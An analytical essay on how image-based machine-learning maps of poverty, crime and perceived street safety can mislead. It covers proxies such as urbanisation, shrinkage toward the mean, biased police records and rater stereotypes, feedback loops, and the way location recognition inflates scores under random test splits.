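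However, a lower correlation within groups does not prove that a model relies on a proxy, because villages differ less from one another than they do from towns, so any imprecise measure ranks them less well. Suppose wealth has a variance of 1 across a country, of which 0.6 is between town and countryside, and a measure has random errors with a variance of 0.43. Its correlation with true wealth is √(1 / 1.43) ≈ 0.84 nationally but √(0.4 / 0.83) ≈ 0.69 within the groups. Some of the fall that Aiken and colleagues found is therefore unavoidable, but an agency working only in rural areas would still get the lower accuracy.

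### What an urban or rural label explains by itself

A clearer test compares the wealth model with a baseline that uses no images. Aiken and colleagues report how strongly wealth correlates with a single yes-or-no variable, whether a region is officially classified as urban. They also trained a model to predict from the images whether a region was urban, and correlated its predictions with wealth. The table shows the squares of these correlations beside the wealth model's R².

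| Country | Wealth predicted from images | Official urban or rural label | Urban status predicted from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Peru | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Honduras | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Indonesia | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Kenya | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Philippines | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Mexico | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
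| United States | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the first four countries, the official label alone does nearly as well as 4,000 image features. The share of the remaining variation that the images explain is

(R² of image model − R² of label) / (1 − R² of label)

which is only about 13% in Indonesia but 54% in Mexico. The proxy therefore accounts for most of the map's accuracy in some countries and not in others.

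Nigeria is an intermediate case. The official urban-rural label explains 32% of the variation in wealth, while the image-based prediction of urban status explains 50%. That prediction is a probability, so it can distinguish a dense city from a small town and a large village from scattered farms. Building density probably explains much of the map's accuracy in Nigeria, even where the official label does not.

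In India and the United States, neither measure of urbanisation explains much, yet the wealth model has an R² of about 0.5. The model must have detected something else, possibly housing, farmland or a region's location within the country. The researchers split the regions at random, so test regions often had neighbours in the training data. They argue that this reflects how agencies use such maps to fill gaps between surveyed places.

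The fixed features may also be part of the reason, since a network trained to predict wealth might find better cues within towns or villages. But Aiken and colleagues note that a 2020 study by Yeh and colleagues, which trained its networks on African survey data, also reported separate results for urban and rural areas. Aiken and colleagues replicate that test in more countries.

### Why poor places look richer on the map

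Aiken and colleagues found that the model overestimated wealth in rural areas and underestimated it in urban ones. This is shrinkage toward the mean, and it would happen even if the model used no proxy. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) gives the example of an image that looks like a place with a wealth score of 80. If the training data include only one such place but thousands with scores around 70, the model will predict something closer to 70, because that lowers its expected error.

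The size of the effect follows from the way these models are trained. A model that minimises squared error well has errors that are unrelated to its predictions. The slope of its predictions against the true values is then

k = Cov(prediction, truth) / Var(truth) = Var(prediction) / Var(truth) = R²

Suppose the average place in a country scores 50 on the index from 0 to 100 that Pettersson and colleagues used in Africa, and a model has an R² of 0.7. On average, its estimate is

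estimate = 50 + 0.7 × (true score − 50)

A village with a true score of 20 will typically get an estimate of 29, and a suburb with a true score of 80 will get 71, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42. If the poverty line is 25, the map puts the village above it. An agency that counted the places below the line would find too few, even though the model's R² is near the top of the published range. This shrinkage can also make programmes look less effective when researchers use mapped wealth as the outcome, a problem that *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (2026) acknowledges in its own study of Chinese and World Bank projects.

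Shrinking every score by the same factor would preserve the order of places, so ranking mistakes come from errors around that average pattern. The direction of these mistakes varied by country. The map ranked rural places as richer than they were in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, and as poorer than they were in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States. There was no clear difference in Honduras or Indonesia.

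Aiken and colleagues tested whether random error could explain this by adding noise to the surveyed wealth data until its errors were as large as the model's. The noise moved some poor villages up the ranking and some rich towns down, so rural places ranked too high, usually by more than they did in the satellite model. But in the Philippines and the United States, the satellite model ranked rural places too low, which random noise cannot explain. The researchers attribute this to the model treating built-up land as a sign of wealth and so missing poor people in towns.

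### A simulated aid programme for the poorest fifth

Aiken and colleagues then simulated a programme that gives aid to the 20% of regions with the lowest predicted wealth. Depending on the country, 54% to 71% of the selected regions were truly among the poorest fifth. When the programme covered only rural regions, the figure was 38% to 73%, and when it covered only urban regions, it was 46% to 65%. Random selection would achieve 20%.

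Another useful comparison is with an agency that has no images but knows which places are rural. Suppose it picks the same number of regions at random from the countryside. From the published shares, it would reach

(share of all regions selected / share of regions that are rural) × share of the poorest fifth that is rural

In Colombia, this is (0.20 / 0.301) × 0.889 ≈ 59%, so the satellite map added at most about 12 percentage points. In Peru, it is about 50%. In Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines, the agency would reach only 28% to 36% of the poorest fifth, well below what the map achieved. In those six countries, the map evidently helped to choose between rural places, perhaps by distinguishing remote villages from those near a town.

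The simulation also shows which group loses places when the map replaces the survey.

| Country | Rural share of aid, by surveyed wealth | Rural share of aid, by satellite map |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% |

The rural share of places also fell in Honduras, India, Indonesia and Mexico, by 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points. Shifts of this size can matter a lot to the smaller group. In the Philippines, the urban share of aid fell from 9.7% to 6.4%, so poor urban areas lost about a third of their places. In Peru, the urban share nearly tripled, from 2.6% to 7.6%.

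Even so, most mistakes probably involve choosing one rural place over a poorer one. At least 29% of the regions selected in Peru were wrong choices, and only 7.6% of all selected regions were urban. So at least 21% of the selected regions were rural places that received aid ahead of poorer ones. The simulation counts regions, not people or money, so it does not show how many households each kind of mistake would affect.

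Aiken and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing forces. Shrinkage moves aid away from the countryside, and reliance on urbanisation moves it away from the urban poor. They checked this by comparing their 100 simulation runs within each country. In the United States, more aid went to rural areas in runs where predicted wealth followed predicted urban status more closely, with a correlation of 0.47. That correlation was 0.19 in the Philippines and between −0.11 and 0.12 in the other eight countries. The evidence for shrinkage was also weak, with correlations no stronger than −0.31. The two forces are a plausible explanation of the differences between countries, but the runs give good support only for reliance on urbanisation, and only in the United States.

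### How far recalibration helped

Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. One of them, mean calibration, adds one constant to all urban estimates and another to all rural ones, so that each group's average matches the survey. This raised R² by at most 0.02 and often brought the division of aid closer to what the survey data would give. But it moved aid towards rural areas in every country, which worsened the error in the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas already received too much, and created a new error in Mexico.

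Threshold calibration sets a separate quota for each group. If 90% of the poorest regions in the training data are rural, 90% of the regions selected will be rural. This corrected the rural share in all ten countries, to within the margin of error. That result was partly to be expected, because the training and test regions were random samples of the same country. Quotas based on an old survey would be wrong if poverty had since shifted to the cities.

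Both methods require reliable urban and rural labels. Neither helped much when the researchers used labels predicted from the images. If the wealth model mistakes a poor settlement for a prosperous town, the model that predicts the labels is likely to mistake it for a town too.

Neither correction changes the order of places within a group. Adding the same constant to every rural estimate leaves the villages in the same order, and a quota only changes how many of them receive aid. The corrections can therefore make the division of aid between town and countryside fairer, but they cannot help an agency find the poorest villages, which requires better information, such as phone records or a new survey.

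### Poor pockets in Sri Lanka

Combining satellite data with mobile phone records can identify poor areas better than either source alone. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13,985 small administrative divisions in Sri Lanka, using an asset index from the 2012 census as the label. The combined model found 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions, while ranking divisions by night-time light found 45%. For the 25 poorest of the larger districts, the combined model found 86%, satellite data alone 69% and phone data alone 67%.

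The researchers kept whole districts out of training, a form of spatially blocked validation. Splitting the divisions at random instead raised the share found by a modest 4.1 percentage points. However, the test districts may not have been fully held out, because the researchers could not establish whether the network that produced the image features had already been trained on labels from those districts.

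Errors were 10.8% higher in divisions whose wealth differed from their neighbours', such as a poor settlement in a prosperous area. The association was stronger for models using only satellite data. Algama and colleagues suggest that these models smooth over local differences, although they have not confirmed this. If they are right, models that link each place to its neighbours could make the problem worse.

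Besides images, the "remote sensing" data in this study include whether a place is urban, its distance from roads, its travel time to larger towns and the location of ethnic groups. A model can use these directly, without inferring them from images. An agency that receives a map described as satellite-based should therefore ask for the full list of inputs, since ethnicity could be influencing where aid goes.

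### Night lights and the size of the district

Another weakness of night-time light as a measure of poverty is that many of the poorest places have none that a satellite can detect. Tan and colleagues describe a method that reduced the average error for these dark settlements by 31%, using their distance from the nearest lights to tell them apart. The improvement is useful, but the model is measuring how remote a village is, so it would still give similar estimates to a poor village and a richer one at the same distance from a town.

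Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, estimated the percentage difference in economic output that goes with a 1% difference in night lights (the elasticity) in Brazil, Italy, the United States, Indonesia and Kenya. At the most local level available, the elasticity was close to one in Italy and the United States and slightly lower in Brazil. It was well below one in Indonesia and Kenya, perhaps because lights miss much farming and informal work.

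Using larger districts can hide this weakness. Ten identical villages together have ten times the light and ten times the output of one village, so a comparison of totals gives an elasticity of one even if light is a poor guide to which village produces more. If μ is the local elasticity and δ measures how closely a district's total light follows the number of places in it, then, leaving aside noise and uneven lighting within districts,

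estimated elasticity ≈ μ + (1 − μ) × δ

With μ = 0.7 and δ = 0.75, the estimate is about 0.93. Fiaschi and colleagues reduce this bias by using output and light per square kilometre and controlling for area, but Indonesia's elasticity still rose towards one when they moved from districts to provinces. Good results for provinces are therefore weak evidence that a map can rank villages.

Their results also include a baseline that uses only area and year, with no image data. On Kenyan counties kept out of training, this baseline reached an R² of 0.85, presumably because Kenya's large counties are sparsely populated, and adding lights raised it to 0.95. In US counties, the baseline reached 0.19, and adding lights raised it to 0.89.

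Errors were largest in the darkest places. The same amount of light corresponded to more output in Kenya and Indonesia than in the other three countries, so a formula from a richer country would underestimate their economies. The study measures output per square kilometre rather than household wealth, but a poverty model that relies on lights would have the same problem.

### Assets, consumption and sudden losses

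Governments usually define poverty by income or consumption, which asset indices do not measure. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues compared their asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty for 331 districts. The rank correlation was 0.65, and eight of the 25 poorest districts by consumption were not among the 25 poorest by assets. Even a perfect map of the asset index would therefore have missed those eight. The two measures may agree less than these figures suggest, because both use data from the same census.

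Images also predict consumption less well than assets. In the study by Jean and colleagues, the R² was 0.37 to 0.55 for consumption and 0.55 to 0.75 for assets. A Sri Lankan study described by Tan and colleagues did better, explaining about 61% of the variation in village consumption. It used high-resolution images to measure building density, roof types and shadows, which indicate building height. These features are signs of accumulated wealth, so the result does not show that images reveal current spending.

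The difference between assets and consumption matters most after a sudden loss of income. A family whose main earner loses a job still has the same roof, road and electricity supply the next day. Its consumption may fall at once, but its asset index changes only when it sells something. A model trained on assets is not trained to detect the loss, and an image of the village might not show it anyway.

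Evidence on slower changes is more encouraging. Tan and colleagues report that Yeh and colleagues' model explained up to 70% of the variation in village wealth and up to 50% of the variation in how district wealth changed over time. Zheng and colleagues have since tested a new model, Tempov, on changes over a decade. They first trained it, without wealth data, on three million pairs of satellite images, each showing the same settlement in two seasons of one year. The model learned to produce similar features for both images, so that a dry season would not be confused with economic decline.

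The researchers then trained and tested it on census data from Malawi (2008 and 2018) and Mozambique (2007 and 2017). Its R² was about 0.86 in Malawi and 0.74 in Mozambique for wealth in a single year, but 0.69 and 0.46 for the change over ten years. Several rival models predicted wealth levels reasonably well but were close to useless for predicting change.

Those results depended on full census data for training. When the researchers used the recent census but only 5% of the earlier one, the R² for change fell to 0.31 in Malawi and 0.29 in Mozambique. They do not report results separately for towns and villages, so it is unclear how much of the measured change was urban growth. A model that detected new buildings could score well on change while missing differences between villages that stayed the same size.

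These tests also don't show that Tempov can detect a bad year. Its training encourages it to ignore differences between seasons, which might include a failed harvest. Its map for 2025 also uses the median of images from 2024 to 2026, which would tend to remove a brief shock. These are inferences from the design. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that tests on income and consumption are still needed, and say that very little public data on either has precise locations.

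### When the last census is old

Defenders of satellite maps reply that an agency's alternative is often worse, such as a ten-year-old census or regional averages. New surveys are also becoming harder to obtain. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud expect few new Demographic and Health Surveys after the cuts to USAID, the US aid agency that coordinated them. Even the weakest result in Aiken and colleagues' simulation, 38% among rural regions, is nearly twice as good as random selection.

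Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this reply. They used each country's earlier census as a prediction of wealth in the later one. The R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, where assuming every place had the average wealth would have been more accurate. Tempov did better on a similar task in reverse. Given the later census and 5% of the earlier one, it estimated earlier wealth with an R² of 0.62 in Malawi and 0.51 in Mozambique.

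The comparison puts the old census at a disadvantage because R² penalises it for a general rise in wealth. Suppose every village gains 10 points over a decade and the standard deviation between villages is 8. The old census then has an R² of 1 − 100/64 ≈ −0.56, but it still ranks every village correctly, so an agency could use it to select the poorest fifth without error. Zheng and colleagues do not report how well the old censuses ranked places. Their figures therefore show that old data can be badly wrong about levels of wealth, but not that it is useless for targeting.

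Tempov also had 5% of the labels for the year it was estimating, which would have helped it get the average right. A fairer test would use the same small sample to correct the overall level of the old census, then compare how many of the poorest villages each method finds. The satellite map could well do better where the census is very old, or where war or migration has changed where people live. Tan and colleagues recommend using such maps to complement surveys rather than replace them, and a small new survey would also show whether a particular map can rank villages.

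## Crime and perceived-safety estimates

Poverty maps use surveys of households that are chosen by a sampling plan and answer the same questions, but police records include an offence only if someone notices it and the police write it down. A model trained on these records therefore estimates recorded crime, which can differ a lot from actual crime. Other models estimate how safe a street looks to people who rate photographs of it. A city could call either model's output a "safety map", although neither directly measures a person's risk of becoming a victim.

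How safe a street looks is still worth estimating for its own sake. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) points out that much violence against women and girls goes unreported, and that fear of it restricts people's movements well beyond places with recorded incidents. Yet most systems that suggest safer walking routes rely on recorded crime. The opposite mistake is also common. According to *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), researchers often use perceived safety as an indicator of crime rates, or equate it with fear of crime, which is a lasting personal trait rather than a momentary reaction to a place.

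### How race and income get into police records

Suppose C offences occur in an area and the police record a share q of them, so that recorded crime is R = C × q. For any characteristic W of the area, such as its average income,

Cov(ln R, W) = Cov(ln C, W) + Cov(ln q, W)

A model trained on recorded crime can improve its score by detecting signs of income, even where crime itself is unrelated to income, if the share of crimes that gets recorded varies with income.

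The share of offences that police record depends partly on where they patrol. *Using Deep Learning and Satellite Imagery* (Maharana, Nguyen and Nsoesie, 2017) cites research showing that drug offences are widespread while drug arrests are concentrated in poorer and less white neighbourhoods. If two districts each have 100 drug offences, and police find 20 in the heavily patrolled one and 5 in the other, a model trained on these records will learn to predict four times as much drug crime on streets resembling the first.

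Reporting can have the opposite effect. *Crime and Visually Perceived Safety of the Built Environment* (Abraham, Kang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that residents of low-income areas may report less vandalism because they trust the police less. The net error in a poor neighbourhood could therefore be positive or negative, depending on the offence. It should be smallest for crimes such as homicide, which the police nearly always learn about.

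### Predicting recorded crime

Maharana, Nguyen and Nsoesie collected nearly 100,000 satellite images of census tracts in Chicago, Los Angeles and St. Louis, along with police records for 2016. They retrained a network to distinguish the 15% of tracts with the highest crime rates from the 15% with the lowest, then fitted a regression using its features. They fitted a separate model to census data on income, unemployment, race and education. The table shows R² for both models. Personal crimes include assault and homicide.

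| City | All crime, images | All crime, census data | Personal crime, images | Personal crime, census data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Los Angeles | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| St. Louis | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that the built environment distinguishes high-crime areas "above and beyond" who lives there. They never combined the image and census models, which would have tested this directly. Still, the images predicted crime better than the census variables did, which suggests that they contained information beyond those variables.

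The satellite model's crime estimates may reflect how many people visit a tract. The study divides crimes by residents, so a tract with a large park, 50 residents and 25 thefts has a rate of 500 per 1,000 residents, although most of the victims may live elsewhere. Some of the highest rates in Los Angeles and St. Louis were in tracts with public parks, which a satellite model can easily recognise. The study had no data on visitors.

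Judging from the study's design, the retraining step may also have raised the scores. Maharana and colleagues describe withholding tracts from the regression but not from the retraining. If the network had already trained on the tracts with the most and least crime, its features partly encoded the crime levels of nearly a third of the test tracts. Models trained in one city predicted crime poorly in the other two, which the researchers attribute to differences in how crime rates are distributed.

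*Measuring the Built Environment with Google Street View and Machine Learning* (Hipp, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that images add information. The study covers 4,518 street segments in Santa Ana, California, each running between two intersections. It classifies the pixels in 108,656 photographs and uses the shares showing people, vehicles, pavement, walls and other categories to model five types of crime recorded in 2018. It controls for racial composition, a measure of disadvantage combining poverty, income, education and single parenthood, and the numbers of residents, employees and shop or restaurant workers on and around each street.

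They measured the improvement with McFadden's pseudo R², which compares the model's log-likelihood with that of a model that contains only an average:

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(average only)

Adding the image features raised the measure of fit from 0.067 to 0.123 for robbery, the largest gain, and from 0.067 to 0.089 for larceny, the smallest in relative terms. This measure is not a share of variation, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table. Extra variables always improve the fit to the same data, and the researchers did not test the models on streets left out of the fitting. But a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the gain for robbery was more than ten times what 13 irrelevant variables would produce by chance. That comparison is somewhat too favourable because neighbouring streets resemble one another.

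Much of the information the photographs add seems to be about how busy a street is. Streets where people filled 0.15% of the picture had about 80% to 100% more larcenies, robberies and aggravated assaults than streets where the photographs showed nobody. Streets with more vehicles and more pavement, which are typical of large car parks, also had more crime. The controls covered workers and residents but not passers-by, so the photographs may have served partly as a pedestrian count. A pedestrian count would be useful to a police force, but it would not show whether a street is run-down or badly designed. The photographs also show only daytime conditions, while about 60% of the city's robberies happen after dark.

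Hipp and colleagues found that walls were associated with less of every crime except robbery, while see-through fences were associated with more car theft, at least up to a point. Residents may have put up the fences because of earlier thefts, so a city shouldn't conclude that fences cause theft.

Images appear less useful in a more recent comparison that did use separate test areas. Guo, Harris and Zhu (2025), in *How well do street view images predict crime rates in London?*, trained models on 1,000 small areas of London and tested them on another 500. The share of renters, the number of shops and other amenities, and access to public transport were generally the best predictors. Street-image features improved the estimates for some offences, including criminal damage and arson. A camera might record damage to buildings and street furniture, but the features could also indicate the kind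 of place where damage is common.

Results also differ by type of crime in other cities. In Los Angeles, the features in *Learning Street View Representations with Spatiotemporal Contrast* explained about 42% of the variation in violent crime but only 18% in petty crime. Uneven reporting of minor offences could explain part of the difference, because it adds variation to the records that photographs would not show.

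### How pairs of photographs become a safety score

Researchers who want to estimate perceived safety usually show people two street photographs and ask which looks safer, rather than asking for a score out of ten, because people who find a street equally safe may score it differently. *Place Pulse*, an online project, collected such choices from volunteers. *Deep Learning the City* (2016) trained models on the project's second version, which covers 56 cities.

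Counting how often each photograph wins would be unfair to one that happened to face very safe-looking rivals. Salesses and colleagues, who created the original *Place Pulse* method, corrected for this in 2013 with the score

Q = (10/3) × (W + average W of the images it beat − average L of the images it lost to + 1)

where W and L are the shares of comparisons that an image wins and loses. An image that wins 70% of its comparisons, against losers that win half of theirs, and loses only to images that themselves lose 30% of theirs, has a score of (10/3) × (0.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 1) ≈ 6.3 out of 10. A network then learns to predict the score from the picture.

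Abraham and colleagues used this approach in Stockholm, where 2,371 residents made 23,710 comparisons between about 5,000 photographs, or roughly nine per photograph. This makes the win rate for an average image rather imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.17. Training on thousands of images averages out this random error, but not a prejudice that most raters share.

### Safe-looking streets with more recorded crime

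The Stockholm team applied the network to about a million photographs and compared the average scores of 387 districts with police records of outdoor crime. Districts with more crime scored as less safe, even after the researchers controlled for income, the share of elderly residents, land use and daytime visitors counted from mobile phones. This held for violence, street theft and vandalism.

The maps nevertheless disagreed in important places. Much of the city centre looked safe but had high recorded crime. Disadvantaged districts in the north looked unsafe but had unusually low rates of recorded street theft and vandalism. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that under-reporting could explain some of that gap.

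Richer districts also looked safer than poorer ones with the same recorded crime rate. This could reflect better upkeep, or raters' assumptions about certain kinds of housing. Many poorer districts consist of high-rise estates that residents may recognise as part of a well-known national building programme. The researchers considered controlling for the share of foreign-born residents but left it out of the final regression, so the results do not show whether the score varies with that share.

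The gap between perceived safety and crime matters because Stockholm had set a target of halving perceived unsafety between 2020 and 2025. Parks and restaurants were associated with higher perceived-safety scores, but restaurants can also attract crime, so a policy that improved the score could leave crime unchanged or increase it.

In Beijing's Chaoyang District, safe-looking streets were slightly more likely to have recorded crime. *Safe or Unsafe?* (2025) classified 9,654 street segments there by whether their safety score was above average and whether police had recorded a theft in 2019. The two measures disagreed on 53.8% of streets, but about 51% would disagree even if the score were unrelated to theft, because the study split the streets near the middle of the scores. Rearranging the published shares shows that 28% of the safe-looking streets had a recorded theft, compared with 22%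 of the unsafe-looking ones. For violent crime, the figures were 10% and 8%.

*Safe or Unsafe?* describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which safer-looking places had more street theft and robbery when the researchers compared street segments or census blocks, but less when they compared the larger block groups. Busy commercial streets probably explain some of the extra crime in safer-looking places, since they tend to be well kept and crowded with potential victims. Because the relationship changes with the size of the area, an agency can't assume that a score that works for districts will identify dangerous streets within them.

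### Racial composition and perceived disorder

The best-known evidence that people judge a neighbourhood by more than its visible condition comes from Chicago. In *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder*, Sampson and Raudenbush (2005) summarise a study they published in 2004. In 1995, their team asked more than 3,500 residents of nearly 500 census block groups how serious litter, graffiti, vacant houses, public drinking, drug dealing and similar problems were. Meanwhile, observers drove slowly down every street in those areas, filming both sides, and trained coders recorded the disorder visible in a random sample of the tapes.

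On its own, observed disorder explained 73% of the differences in perceived disorder between neighbourhoods. But when the researchers added racial and economic composition to the model, the association with observed physical disorder disappeared and the association with observed social disorder fell by half. At the same level of observed disorder, residents perceived more disorder where more of their neighbours were Black, Latino or poor.

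Black residents perceived less disorder than white residents of the same block group, but residents of every ethnic group, including Black residents, perceived more disorder as the Black share of the population rose. The increase was steepest among Latinos. Sampson and Raudenbush attribute this pattern to a widely shared stereotype that links Black neighbourhoods with disorder. Simple hostility towards another group does not explain it well.

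The cameras recorded only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., so they may have missed disorder that residents knew about. If neighbourhoods with more Black residents had more unrecorded disorder, racial composition would appear to affect perceptions even without stereotyping. The researchers tested this with 725 community leaders who worked in the neighbourhoods but lived elsewhere. The share of Black residents still predicted the leaders' perceptions after adjustment for observed disorder and residents' own reports. This makes hidden local knowledge a less likely explanation, although survey answers also measure such knowledge imperfectly.

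The consequence for an image model follows from how it trains. Suppose raters' scores for how unsafe a street looks are

rating = a × D + b × M + e

where D is visible disorder, M stands for visible features that raters associate with poor or minority neighbourhoods, and e is individual variation. As with the disease labels, a model learns the average for images that look alike, here a × D + b × M. More raters reduce the effect of e but leave b unchanged. The model would then score two equally clean streets differently if one had, for example, the shop signs or housing of a Black neighbourhood, and its accuracy against new ratings from similar people would look excellent.

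The Chicago results don't prove that b is above zero for any particular image model. The residents knew their areas and could see who lived there, while an online rater sees one photograph of a place that may be unfamiliar. The interviewers also asked about disorder, not safety. Testing whether b is above zero for a model would require comparing its scores on streets with the same observed disorder but different racial composition, which none of the image-rating studies in this section reports doing.

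### Vision-language models and human raters

General vision-language models can rate safety without training on such comparisons. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) asked four of these models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to classify *Place Pulse* photographs from 56 cities as safe or unsafe. All four date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

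The models reached average F1 scores of 65% to 69%. F1 combines precision P (the share of streets called safe that raters also considered safe) and recall R (the share of safe streets that the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This result is weaker than it sounds because raters considered 49% of the images safe, so a program that called every street safe could get an F1 score of up to 2 × 0.49 / 1.49 ≈ 66%. The models also leaned heavily toward "safe", classifying only 5.5% to 25% of images as unsafe, while raters considered 51% unsafe. The comparison between cities is better evidence that the models responded to the scenes. They tended to find more unsafe streets in the same cities where human raters did, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71.

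Each model also had to give three keywords to justify its answer. Upkeep, greenery and residential character went with "safe", while dilapidation, barred windows and a lack of pedestrians went with "unsafe". The researchers in Phoenix told GPT-4o to use several of these same signs to estimate poverty. A safety map and a poverty map made this way could therefore look alike without providing independent evidence about a neighbourhood. However, the keywords are the models' justifications and may not be what determined the answers.

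Beneduce and colleagues then told the models to answer as people of different genders and races. GPT-5.1 rated 46.5% of the images unsafe when answering as a woman and 24.5% when answering as a man. The models' answers with no identity specified agreed most with those they gave as a man. Answering as a Black person raised the share of images rated unsafe from about 22% to 44% in one model and from 19% to 29% in GPT-5.1, but lowered it slightly in Gemini. These results concern the imagined viewer, so they do not show that the models rate Black neighbourhoods as less safe, or how real women or Black residents would answer.

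Most *Place Pulse* raters came from richer countries. The models' outputs matched the human ratings much less in cities in poorer regions, partly because raters considered more streets there unsafe, so a model that usually outputs "safe" matched the ratings less often. It is unclear whether local residents would have agreed with the raters or the models.

Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, examined disagreement among people more directly. Twelve members of community organisations in Montreal described 100 street scenes, half of them photographs and half synthetic images, on 30 dimensions ranging from vegetation to overall impression. Mushkani measured how far they agreed with Krippendorff's α:

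α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The measure of agreement is 1 when people agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Agreement was highest on features such as whether people or seats were present. Seven vision-language models tended to match people better on the dimensions where people agreed, and most did better on visible features than on impressions. The best model's average score across all dimensions was only 0.31 out of 1. But each scene had just one to three human descriptions, so the "consensus" was sometimes one person's opinion, and even a good model could not have matched it consistently.

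In a follow-up, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) argues that researchers should report such disagreement beside every model score and treat a refusal to judge as a result. A safety map based on averages hides this information. A street that half the raters find safe and half find threatening can have the same score as one that everybody finds unremarkable. A city would want to know if the raters who feel threatened are mostly women.

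### When estimates steer patrols

A crime model can also alter the data its developers later use to retrain it. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a year. Residents report 30 in each, and patrols discover another 40 in total, split in proportion to each district's share of patrols. If one district starts with 60% of the patrols, the police record 30 + 24 = 54 crimes there and 30 + 16 = 46 in the other, although the true numbers are equal.

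What happens next depends on the rule for assigning patrols. If the city divides them in proportion to recorded crime, a district with a share s of the patrols will have a share of

0.3 + 0.4s

the following year, and the imbalance gradually disappears, because residents' reports correct it. For offences that only patrols discover, such as many drug offences, nothing corrects it and the split stays at 60 to 40. And if the city sends every patrol to whichever district ranks higher, the records become 70 and 30, which appears to confirm the original ranking every year.

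An image model retrained on those records could spread the error to other districts. It would associate the patrolled district's appearance with crime and raise its estimates for similar-looking districts, including ones that have had few patrols. Without retraining, the loop would not form, but the bias in the original records would remain.

The published work on this loop concerns predictive-policing systems that use past crime records. Mushkani cites Lum and Isaac (2016) and Ensign and colleagues (2018) for the finding that such systems can end up predicting future policing instead of crime. Lum and Isaac ran a simulation with drug-crime records from Oakland, and Ensign and colleagues used a mathematical model, so neither observed the loop in a working police department. None of the image studies described here directed patrols, so the feedback risk for image models is an inference from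 how police records arise. A city could reduce this risk by leaving out offences that officers discovered on patrol, although the labels would then depend even more on which residents call the police.

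## Recognising the location instead of reading the scene

An image model that can identify the city or district in an image can return a value typical of that place without assessing the scene. The estimate appears to be based on what the street looks like, but someone could have made it from the address alone.

Networks have been able to recognise places for at least a decade. *PlaNet* (2016) divided the earth into cells and estimated the probability that a photograph came from each one. Useful clues include the language of street signs and the side of the road on which cars drive. In a small experiment, the network located street-view scenes better than people did. *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that retrieves likely locations for a photograph and then ranks them, with the best results so far on standard tests of both internet photographs and street-view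 images. General vision-language models also recognise places. *AI Sees Your Location* (Huang, Huang and colleagues) tested four of them on 1,200 images. The models named the correct city up to 53.8% of the time, and did substantially better in economically developed, densely populated places.

Suppose a model does nothing except recognise places. Its best estimate for an image is

estimate = Σ P(k | image) × ȳ_k

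where P(k | image) is the probability that the image shows place k, and ȳ_k is the average value there in the training data. If the model gives an 80% probability to a district with an average income of $90,000 and 20% to one with $40,000, it will estimate 0.8 × 90,000 + 0.2 × 40,000 = $80,000. The condition of the particular street does not enter the calculation.

This works because nearby places tend to have similar values. Builders often put up a whole district at about the same time, households with similar incomes live near one another, and a main road pollutes every block along it. Recognition can therefore produce a fairly accurate map of a city, but it will miss a poor block in a rich district, and its estimate for a street will stay the same when conditions on that street change.

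### Random and spatially blocked tests

Researchers often test a model on a random share of their images, so most test images have training images from the same neighbourhood. This rewards models that recognise the location. Suppose a city has four districts with average disease rates of 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%, and the tracts in each district vary around its average with a standard deviation of one point. The total variance is 6, with 5 between districts and 1 within them. A model that recognises only the district can predict its average, so its errors have a variance of 1. Another model detects damp housing, which is related to disease in the same way everywhere, and its errors have a variance of 3.

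With a random split, the district model has trained on tracts from all four districts. It predicts each district's average correctly and misses only the variation within districts, so its R² is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The damp model's R² is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Spatially blocked validation withholds one whole district at a time, so the district model has no average to return for the test district. If it uses the average of the other three instead, it estimates 10% for the district at 6% and 8% for the district at 12%. Its R² drops to about −0.65, which is worse than always predicting the city average, while the damp model's R² stays at 0.5. A city that relied on the random split would choose the wrong model for a new district.

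The gap between scores on random and blocked splits depends on the label. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for urban prediction, found that random splits gave higher scores for most tasks and models. The gap was largest for densely sampled quantities such as population, where a test point is likely to have a training point nearby, and smaller for GDP, which had coarser data. Models that used coordinates instead of images also scored much higher with random splits on the dense tasks, which shows that location alone can raise a score.

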